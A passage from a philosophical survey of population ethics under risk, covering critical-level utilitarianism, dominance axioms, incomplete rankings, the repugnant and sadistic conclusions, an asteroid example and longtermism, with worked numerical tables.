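|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann likelier | Ann 2 | Ann 2, Carla 1 | nobody | Ben 1 |
| Ben likelier | Ann 2 | Carla 1 | Ben 1 | Ben 1 |

If an empty world counts as 0, the square-root criterion ranks the second option higher, at 1.25 against about 1.11. Spears and Zuber attribute this to the criterion's aversion to the inequality between Ann and Carla, and compare it to "levelling down", or making people worse off for the sake of equality. That diagnosis looks wrong, because average utilitarianism has no aversion to inequality and also ranks the second option higher, at 1.25 against 1.125. Most of the effect comes from averaging within each outcome.

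Their first theorem keeps the conditions of the 1998 theorem but replaces existence independence with the axiom about chances of existence. Together these conditions are equivalent to maximizing the expected value of Σᵢ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)], which still contains the function g but no longer contains φ.

The proof can be illustrated with two gambles involving two groups of people and one further person, Dev. In the first, there is a one-in-three chance that they all exist together, and otherwise nobody exists. In the second, each group has a one-in-three chance of existing alone, and so does Dev. Everybody has the same chance of existing in both gambles. If the first gamble were better, it would remain better after we improved the second by moving a small enough probability from Dev to someone who would have a slightly better life. But the axiom implies that the improved second gamble is better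 than the first, which is a contradiction. Moving probability to someone with a slightly worse life similarly shows that the second gamble is not better. The gambles are therefore equally good, so the value of everyone existing together is the sum of the values of each group existing alone and Dev existing alone.

This shows that the axiom is stronger than it looks. It ignores who exists alongside whom, which is precisely what egalitarians think matters. Someone who rejects ex-ante Pareto because of Myerson's example has the same reason to reject this axiom. (The 2023 journal version leaves out empty populations.)

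### Dominance for people sure to exist

In *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) do not assume expected utility for either society or individuals. They rely instead on stochastic dominance. One individual prospect dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each utility level and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

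| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 |
| Second | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 |

Bob is sure to exist. The first prospect gives him an even chance of a utility of 1 or 7, and the second an even chance of 1 or 9, so the second dominates and is better for him. Ann exists only in state 1 and has a utility of 1 there in both prospects, so she is unaffected. Yet expected average utilitarianism ranks the second prospect lower, because it puts Bob's best result in the state where Ann's low utility pulls down the average. The square-root version of Fleurbaey's criterion also ranks the second prospect lower, giving it a value of 2.5 and the first a value of 4.

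This is a better argument against the average rule than the one in Theorem 8, because every life in this example has positive utility, so the argument doesn't depend on lives worse than neutral.

Gustafsson and colleagues turn the example into an axiom. It applies when two prospects have the same people in each state, and anyone who might not exist has a single utility level that is the same in both prospects. If rearranging the states in the same way for everyone who is sure to exist leaves each of them at least as well off in one prospect as in the other, the first prospect is at least as good, and it is better if any of them is strictly better off. Myerson's example would require swapping the states for one person but not the other, so the axiom does not apply and an egalitarian can accept it.

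The other main axiom, social statewise dominance, requires that a prospect with a better outcome in every state be better overall, and the version they use also covers ties. The unusual average rule in McCarthy and colleagues' theorem ranks Ann and Bob's second prospect higher, but it violates statewise dominance. If one state contains one person at 10 and the other a hundred people at 1, replacing the hundred with one person at 0.9 lowers the average in that state but raises the ratio of expected total utility to expected population from about 1.1 to 5.45.

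The remaining axioms, which concern riskless outcomes, are completeness, anonymity, continuity, and the existence of a welfare level such that adding a person at that level to a population already living at it is neither better nor worse. Average utilitarians can accept them all. The theorem derives the same rule as Spears and Zuber's, including the use of expected value for society.

The proof first shows that riskless comparisons don't depend on unaffected people and that the critical level is constant. These results yield critical-level generalized utilitarianism for riskless outcomes. The proof then moves everyone's utilities into one state.

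| Step | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prospect | (8, 5, –, –) | (–, 6, 3, –) |
| Fill and relabel | (8, 5, 2, 2) | (–, –, 6, 3) |
| Swap for the last two people | (8, 5, 6, 3) | (–, –, 2, 2) |

The first change adds two people at the critical level to state 1 and changes who has the 6 and the 3 in state 2. Neither state becomes better or worse, so by statewise dominance the whole prospect is as good as before. The last two people are now sure to exist, and the second change swaps each one's utilities between the two states. By the dominance axiom, the prospect is again as good as before. State 2 now contains only people at the critical level. We can do the same to any other prospect and then compare the two by their sums in state 1. Those sums give equal weight to the contributions from both original states, so the theorem yields expected value without assuming it.

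Together, the axioms imply indifference in Myerson's example, although no single axiom does. An egalitarian must therefore reject one of them, and the Ann and Bob case makes the dominance axiom hard to give up. Diamond's supporters object instead to statewise dominance, which rules out their preference for a fair toss just as expected utility does.

### Populations that society cannot rank

Gustafsson and colleagues assume that society can rank any two riskless outcomes, whatever their populations. John Broome has described a common intuition that adding a person to the world is often ethically neutral over a range of levels of well-being. This intuition counts against the assumption, and a single critical level cannot capture it because adding anyone above that level makes the world better. Supporters of the intuition usually replace the level with an interval, as critical-band generalized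 utilitarianism does.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, explain why an interval is the natural choice. Suppose the new population is unranked against the old one whether the added person has utility 1 or utility 3. The same must then be true at utility 2. If adding someone at 2 made the population at least as good as before, adding someone at 3 would too, since raising a person's utility cannot make the population worse. Likewise, if adding someone at 2 made the population at most as good as before, so would adding someone at 1. The interval is bounded if a sufficiently wretched extra life makes the population worse and a sufficiently good one makes it better.

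They also correct a common confusion between the critical-band approach and critical-range utilitarianism. To rank populations of different sizes, critical-range utilitarianism requires one to be better than the other at every critical level in the interval, while the critical-band approach requires it only to be at least as good at every level. If the interval runs from 0 to 2 inclusive, adding someone at exactly 2 is an improvement under the critical-band approach but leaves the populations unranked under critical-range utilitarianism. The theories coincide only if the interval excludes its endpoints.

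Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, study such gaps under risk. They drop completeness but keep the other main conditions of expected utility. Society then has a set of value functions, and ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if its expected value is at least as high on every function. Their Pareto-like axiom, Personal Good, applies to two lotteries when each possible person has the same chance of existing in both. If each person's prospects conditional on existing are also the same in both, the lotteries are equally good. If some people's conditional prospects are better in one lottery, in the sense of stochastic dominance, and everyone else's are the same, that lottery is better.

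Personal Good makes each value function additive. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben will exist, and we can add Carla either to Ann's outcome or to Ben's. Everyone has the same chances in both cases, so adding Carla must contribute the same value in either outcome. No average rule can satisfy this. If society can also rank any two riskless outcomes that contain the same people, the functions must share a single g and can differ only in their critical levels. This gives the first theorem, in which society has a set of critical levels and one lottery is at least as good as another if it is at least as good under every level in the set.

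The set could contain every number, in which case society could never rank riskless populations of different sizes. Lederman and colleagues find this implausible, because even a tiny difference in expected population size would then prevent us from saying that a lottery in which everyone has a utility of 2 is better than one in which everyone has 1.

### A gamble on three people or one

The second theorem reduces the set to a single level by adding Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is not better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other. For example, suppose one option gives an even chance of three people or one, and another guarantees two. In both options, one person exists for certain and two others each have an even chance of existing. If everyone who exists has the same utility, Personal Good makes the options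 equally good.

Now let the critical levels run from 0 to 10. The person who is sure to exist has a utility of 5, and so does everyone in the sure option. In the gamble, the other two have 6 if they exist. With g leaving utilities as they are, the scores at the two ends of the interval are:

| Option or outcome | Critical level 0 | Critical level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three people (5, 6, 6) | 17 | −13 |
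| One person (5) | 5 | −5 |
| Two people for certain (5, 5) | 10 | −10 |
| Even chance of three or one | 11 | −9 |

The gamble scores 1 more than the sure option at every critical level, and Personal Good also implies that it is better. But neither of its outcomes is at least as good as the sure outcome of two people, because three people score lower than two at a critical level of 10, and one person scores lower than two at a critical level of 0. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the gamble is not better. We can construct a case like this for any interval, however narrow, so only a single critical level is consistent with all the axioms. The argument also rules out gaps in the ranking of populations of the same size, so the second theorem no longer needs to assume that society can rank them.

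Negative Dominance seems the best assumption for a defender of incompleteness to reject. Lederman and colleagues say that without it, it is hard to explain why the gamble is better, since none of the gamble's possible outcomes is at least as good as the alternative. The table suggests an explanation. If the critical level is low, the chance of three people more than makes up for the risk of one, and if it is high, the chance of one makes up for the risk of three. Someone who thinks the critical level is vague can say that the gamble is better however we make that level precise. Lederman and colleagues can answer the charge that principles of this kind are generally suspect, because Negative Dominance, unlike some earlier ones, does not conflict with stochastic dominance. That makes the principle consistent, but someone with a vague critical level still has no strong reason to accept it. Rejecting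 it leaves the first theorem intact, so the value functions remain additive and the average rule is still excluded.

A defender could instead reject Personal Good, either for egalitarian reasons or because it makes no sense to identify the same person across outcomes in which different people exist. The most radical response is to deny that we can learn how good populations are by studying gambles over them. If the ranking of outcomes is more basic than the ranking of lotteries, someone with independent reasons to think two populations are incomparable can conclude that one of the lottery axioms is false without knowing which. But this response would also undermine Harsanyi's original argument, in which he uses axioms about risk to show how society should rank riskless distributions.

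## The critical level and the value of a long human future

Theorem 7 permits any critical level from zero upwards. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, argue for a positive level because it avoids what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Suppose 10 billion people each have a lifetime utility of 50. With a critical level of zero, their total score is 500 billion, so 501 billion people at 1 rank higher. With a critical level of 10, their score is 400 billion, and no number of people at 1 can match it, because each such life subtracts 9 from the total.

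### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

Blackorby and colleagues derive the repugnant conclusion without assuming that utilities should be added up. They use a principle called Pareto plus, which states that adding a person with positive lifetime utility is an improvement if nobody else is affected. If 10 people have a lifetime utility of 100 each, Pareto plus implies that adding 990 people at 1 is an improvement. The average is then 1.99, so unless we favour inequality, it is at least as good for all 1,000 people to have 1.99, and better still for them all to have 2. A population of 1,000 people at 2 is therefore better than one of 10 people at 100, and the same steps work from any starting point.

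Blackorby and colleagues reject Pareto plus because it seems to give interests to people who do not exist. In their view, nobody gains by coming into existence. This reason is weaker than it looks, because nobody gains by staying out of existence either, yet they hold that adding a life with negative utility makes an outcome worse. They could reply that a miserable person exists and has a complaint. But that reply does not support a positive critical level, which implies that adding someone whose utility is positive but below that level makes an outcome worse, even though nobody has a complaint.

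A positive critical level can also make it better to add a bad life than to add good ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. At a level of 10, adding one person with a utility of −5 changes the score by −15, while adding two people with a utility of 1 changes it by −18. *Population ethics under risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson, 2023) describes a stronger version, in which any population of bad lives, however bad, is better than some population of good ones. At the same level, a million people at −100 score −110 million, while 12.3 million people at 1 score −110.7 million. Lowering the level increases the number of good lives needed, but only a level of zero removes the problem.

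A total utilitarian can reply that the sadistic conclusion is worse than the repugnant one, since every life in the repugnant conclusion is worth living, and that a positive critical level only raises the welfare level at which the repugnant conclusion arises. At a critical level of 10, 401 billion people at 11 outrank 10 billion at 50, so the advantage of a positive level depends on how good a life at 11 is. Some population ethicists no longer treat the repugnant conclusion as disqualifying. In an online discussion of Thornley (2021), *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, Dean Spears urged colleagues to stop writing as if a satisfactory theory had to avoid it, and Thornley agreed that a theory could imply it and still be satisfactory.

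If adding mediocre lives is bad at all, adding enough of them must be worse than adding one bad life, as a defender of a positive critical level can point out. But this is a reason to doubt that adding mediocre lives is bad. The sadistic conclusion seems to me harder to accept than the repugnant conclusion only if lives just above neutral are actually good, and many people who find the repugnant conclusion repugnant are imagining lives that aren't good.

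A positive critical level does not imply that it would be good to end lives that fall below it, though this is a common objection. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with a critical level of 2 and two people whose lifetime utilities are 4 and 1. The score is 2 − 1 = 1. If killing the second person would reduce their lifetime utility to 0, the score would fall to 2 − 2 = 0, because the victim still counts as someone who has lived. If the second person had never existed, the score would have been 2, so creating this person lowers the score and killing them lowers it further.

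### Small chances of excellent populations

Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that risk brings back a form of the repugnant conclusion even with a positive level. Take a level of 10 again, and compare two options. The first guarantees 10 billion people at 50, which scores 400 billion. The second has a 99.9 per cent chance of producing 100 billion people at 1, and a 0.1 per cent chance of producing 13,000 billion people at 110. Its expected score is

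0.999 × (−900) + 0.001 × 1,300,000 = 400.9 billion

so the gamble is better, although it will almost certainly replace excellent lives with a larger number of lives barely worth living. Making the bad result more likely does not help, since a large enough prize can always compensate.

They prove this for any theory that maximizes the expectation of a value with no upper limit. If x is the sure outcome, y the bad outcome and p its probability, the gamble wins whenever the prize z satisfies

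V(z) > [V(x) − pV(y)] / (1 − p)

Total utilitarianism therefore has the same problem, as does average utilitarianism if there is no limit to how good a life can be. Critical-level views avoid the problem only if the value of populations is limited, for instance because individual utility and population size are both limited. Arrhenius and Stefánsson are sceptical of theories that bound value, though they concede that their results give some reason to reconsider.

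The comparison with the repugnant conclusion is a little unfair to critical-level views. In the repugnant conclusion, the low-quality lives make the larger population better, whereas here they count against the gamble, and the small chance of an excellent population makes up for them. So the result is more an objection to maximizing expected value when the stakes have no limit than to a positive critical level, and it does not help us choose between a level of 0 and a level of 10.

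### The asteroid

The 2003 paper ends with an example in which the right choice depends on the critical level. In 2100, astronomers discover an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth. If society does nothing, 10 billion people will have lived, with an average utility of 50. A very costly programme has an even chance of diverting the asteroid. If it works, 20 billion people will live, with an average utility of 40. If it fails, only 10 billion will have lived, and their sacrifices will have reduced their average utility to 35.

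In the last row of the table, success leads to 1,000 billion people instead of 20 billion, again with an average of 40. Totals and populations are in billions, and α is the critical level.

| Option | Expected total utility | Expected population | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 | 10 | 500 − 10α |
| Act, with 20 billion people if it works | 575 | 15 | 575 − 15α |
| Act, with 1,000 billion people if it works | 20,175 | 505 | 20,175 − 505α |

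In the original example, acting raises expected total utility by 75 and expected population by 5. It is better than doing nothing if 75 is greater than 5α, which means that the critical level must be below 15, as Blackorby and colleagues state. The same reasoning gives a general rule. An action that raises expected population is better if and only if

α < (gain in expected total utility) / (gain in expected population)

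For an action that lowers expected population, the comparison is reversed, and the level must be above the ratio of the two losses.

The threshold of 15 is far below the average of 40 that people would have if the programme worked, because the sacrifices of the first 10 billion are large compared with a future of only 20 billion. With 1,000 billion people, those sacrifices hardly matter. The gains are 19,675 and 495, and the threshold rises to about 39.7. As the future grows, the threshold approaches 40, whatever the chance of success. (A small chance does slow the approach. If the programme had only a 1 per cent chance of working, the threshold with 1,000 billion people would be about 24.9.)

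So when the possible future is vast, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the average life in it would be above the critical level. A total utilitarian would act, and so would someone with a level of 30. Someone with a level of 45 would let the asteroid hit, even though this prevents the existence of people whose lives would have been well worth living. Only the zero of the utility scale has a fixed meaning, so we cannot say whether 45 is an extreme level without describing the lives that the numbers represent. An expected average utilitarian would also let the asteroid hit, because acting lowers the expected average from 50 to 37.5, but would do so however long the future was.

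### Levels that change with population size

Theorem 8 allows the critical level to depend on the number of people. The calculation then uses only the critical levels for the people the action might add. In the original example, acting is better if the average critical level between the 10-billionth and the 20-billionth person is below 15. In the longer version, the average between the 10-billionth and the 1,000-billionth person must be below about 39.7.

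A critical level that rises with population size can make a moderately long future good and a very long one bad. Suppose the level is 0 up to 20 billion people and 50 from then on, and average wellbeing is 40 however many people there are. Acting is then better if success means 20 billion people, but worse if it means 1,000 billion.

### Aversion to catastrophe

Critical-level utilitarianism is neutral towards risks about population size, but many people would prefer 10 billion lives for certain to an even chance of 5 or 15 billion equally good ones. The framework of Theorem 8 allows this preference. Suppose everyone has a utility of 20, and the critical level is 0 for each of the first 10 billion people and 10 for each additional person. The certain option then has a value of 200 billion, while the gamble has a value of either 100 billion or 250 billion, for an expected value of 175 billion.

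The economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber have studied a different approach, in which society is averse to catastrophe in general. Such a rule applies a curved function to the total before taking the expected value, as φ does in the 1998 theorem of Bossert and colleagues. For example, with a critical level of zero, we could replace the total T, in billions, with 1 − e^(−T/200). This particular curve keeps existence independence and has an upper limit of 1, so the gambles in Arrhenius and Stefánsson's argument cannot always rank higher.

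In this example, aversion to catastrophe counts against trying to stop the asteroid, although one might expect the opposite. Doing nothing gives 0.918. Acting gives at most 0.913, because failing to divert the asteroid gives 0.826 and success cannot give more than 1. The curved rule therefore favours doing nothing, no matter how many people would live if the programme worked. The rule is averse to the worst outcome, which here is a failed rescue rather than extinction itself. If the programme cost nothing, the rule would favour acting.

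The curve also conflicts with ex-ante Pareto. Suppose the same 10 billion people could either have 50 each for certain or face an even chance of all having 80 or all having 35. Given the Bernoulli hypothesis, the gamble is better for each person, with an expected utility of 57.5. But the rule ranks the gamble lower, at 0.904 against 0.918. The size-dependent levels avoid this conflict because they don't affect the ranking when the population is fixed.

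### Deferring to future people

Another argument for caution is based on the affected people's attitudes to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of rational choice that allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. On one version, a person multiplies each possible improvement over the worst outcome by the square of its probability. An even chance of 10 or 0 is then worth ¼ × 10 = 2.5, instead of 5. Buchak also argues that when we choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Richard Pettigrew argues that if total utilitarians accept this for future people, they may have to favour human extinction, because survival could go very badly.

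Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that respect for people's attitudes supports a different calculation from Pettigrew's. Mogensen (2022), a working paper with the same title, gives an example of two people who each have a utility of 5. Society could instead toss a coin to give one of them 11 and the other 0. If we apply the cautious weights to total utility, as Pettigrew does, we toss the coin, because the total is certain to rise from 10 to 11. But both people would rather keep their 5, because the toss is worth only 2.75 to each. If the point of using their attitudes is to make our choice justifiable to them, we should apply the weights to each person's prospects and then add up the results.

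Mogensen points out that this calculation cannot be done if Blackorby and colleagues are right to leave the value of a prospect undefined for people who might not exist. Restricted to people who are certain to exist, the principle would give almost no guidance about the distant future. Mogensen also considers a rule that evaluates people's prospects conditional on which population exists. In an example from the working paper, adding a person with a good life to one state of a gamble lowers the gamble's value under this rule from about 6.7 to 4.6.

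A defender could borrow the method of Theorem 7 and fill each gap with a life at the critical level. This makes the calculation possible, but a person with a 50 per cent chance of existing would then contribute only a quarter of the excess over the level. Creating one person for certain would be worth twice as much as a lottery that creates exactly one of two possible people, with the same utility. Any particular person's chance of existing in the distant future is tiny, so that whole future would count for almost nothing. Expected utility avoids these problems because the order of the two steps makes no difference.

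### Populations of any size

The 2003 theorems assume finitely many states, each with a finite population, so every expected total is finite. The philosopher Zachary Goodsell showed that serious problems can arise without this restriction. They resemble the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with ever smaller chances of ever larger prizes has an infinite expected value.

A case of this kind has infinitely many states, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The possible people form groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and everyone who exists has the same good life.

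| Prospect | State 1 (½) | State 2 (¼) | State 3 (⅛) | State 4 (1/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Group 1: 2 people | Group 2: 4 people | Group 3: 8 people | Group 4: 16 people |
| Second | Nobody | Group 1: 2 people | Groups 1–2: 6 people | Groups 1–3: 14 people |

In the second prospect, each group exists in every state after its own. Group 1 exists with a probability of ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, the same as in the first prospect, and the same holds for every other group. Each possible person therefore has identical chances in both prospects, so McCarthy and colleagues' axiom of Anteriority implies that the prospects are equally good. But the first prospect contains two more people in every state, so if those lives are above the critical level, it is better in every state.

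With finitely many states this cannot happen, because the last group would have no later states to exist in. That keeps the 2003 theorems consistent, but it is no reason to think population size really has a limit. Anyone who assigns some probability to every possible length of the human future and wants to extend the theorems to such cases has to give something up.

### A longer future or a better one

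In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the value of our options depends most on their effects on the far future. Their argument depends on how many people might live. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, even a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, means at least 100 trillion expected future people. Under critical-level utilitarianism, the value of these lives is their number multiplied by the difference between their average utility and the critical level. That difference could be small or negative, so a large expected population does not by itself make survival valuable.

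Greaves and MacAskill distinguish preventing extinction from improving the future we will have if we survive. Southan (2022) notes in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* that the second goal lets them make their case without assuming that it is good to add people with lives worth living. They argue that any plausible view must count higher average well-being, given survival, as a worthwhile goal.

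Under the critical-level formula, a future of N people with an average utility of u is worth N(u − α), where α is the critical level. Making the future 1 per cent longer with the same average adds 0.01N(u − α), while making every life 1 per cent better adds 0.01Nu. These gains are equal for a total utilitarian, for whom α is zero. If the average is 40 and the critical level is 30, the improvement in quality is worth four times as much as the extension. If the level is 39, it is worth forty times as much. If the level is 45, the extension does harm unless the average first rises above 45. A positive critical level therefore weakens the case for preventing extinction but not the case for improving the long-run future.

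Longtermists often argue that preventing extinction deserves special priority because extinction removes every later generation. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, reply that this argument assumes the population would at least partly recover from smaller disasters. They find that in standard population models, some other interventions also have lasting benefits, large enough to make them at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. For example, if a disaster killed a tenth of the population and made every later generation a tenth smaller, preventing it would preserve a tenth of the future population.

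The critical level has little effect on that comparison. Both interventions mainly add people, so if average utility is the same, a change in the level scales the value of both by the same factor. The level matters much more when we compare either intervention with a policy that makes future lives better.
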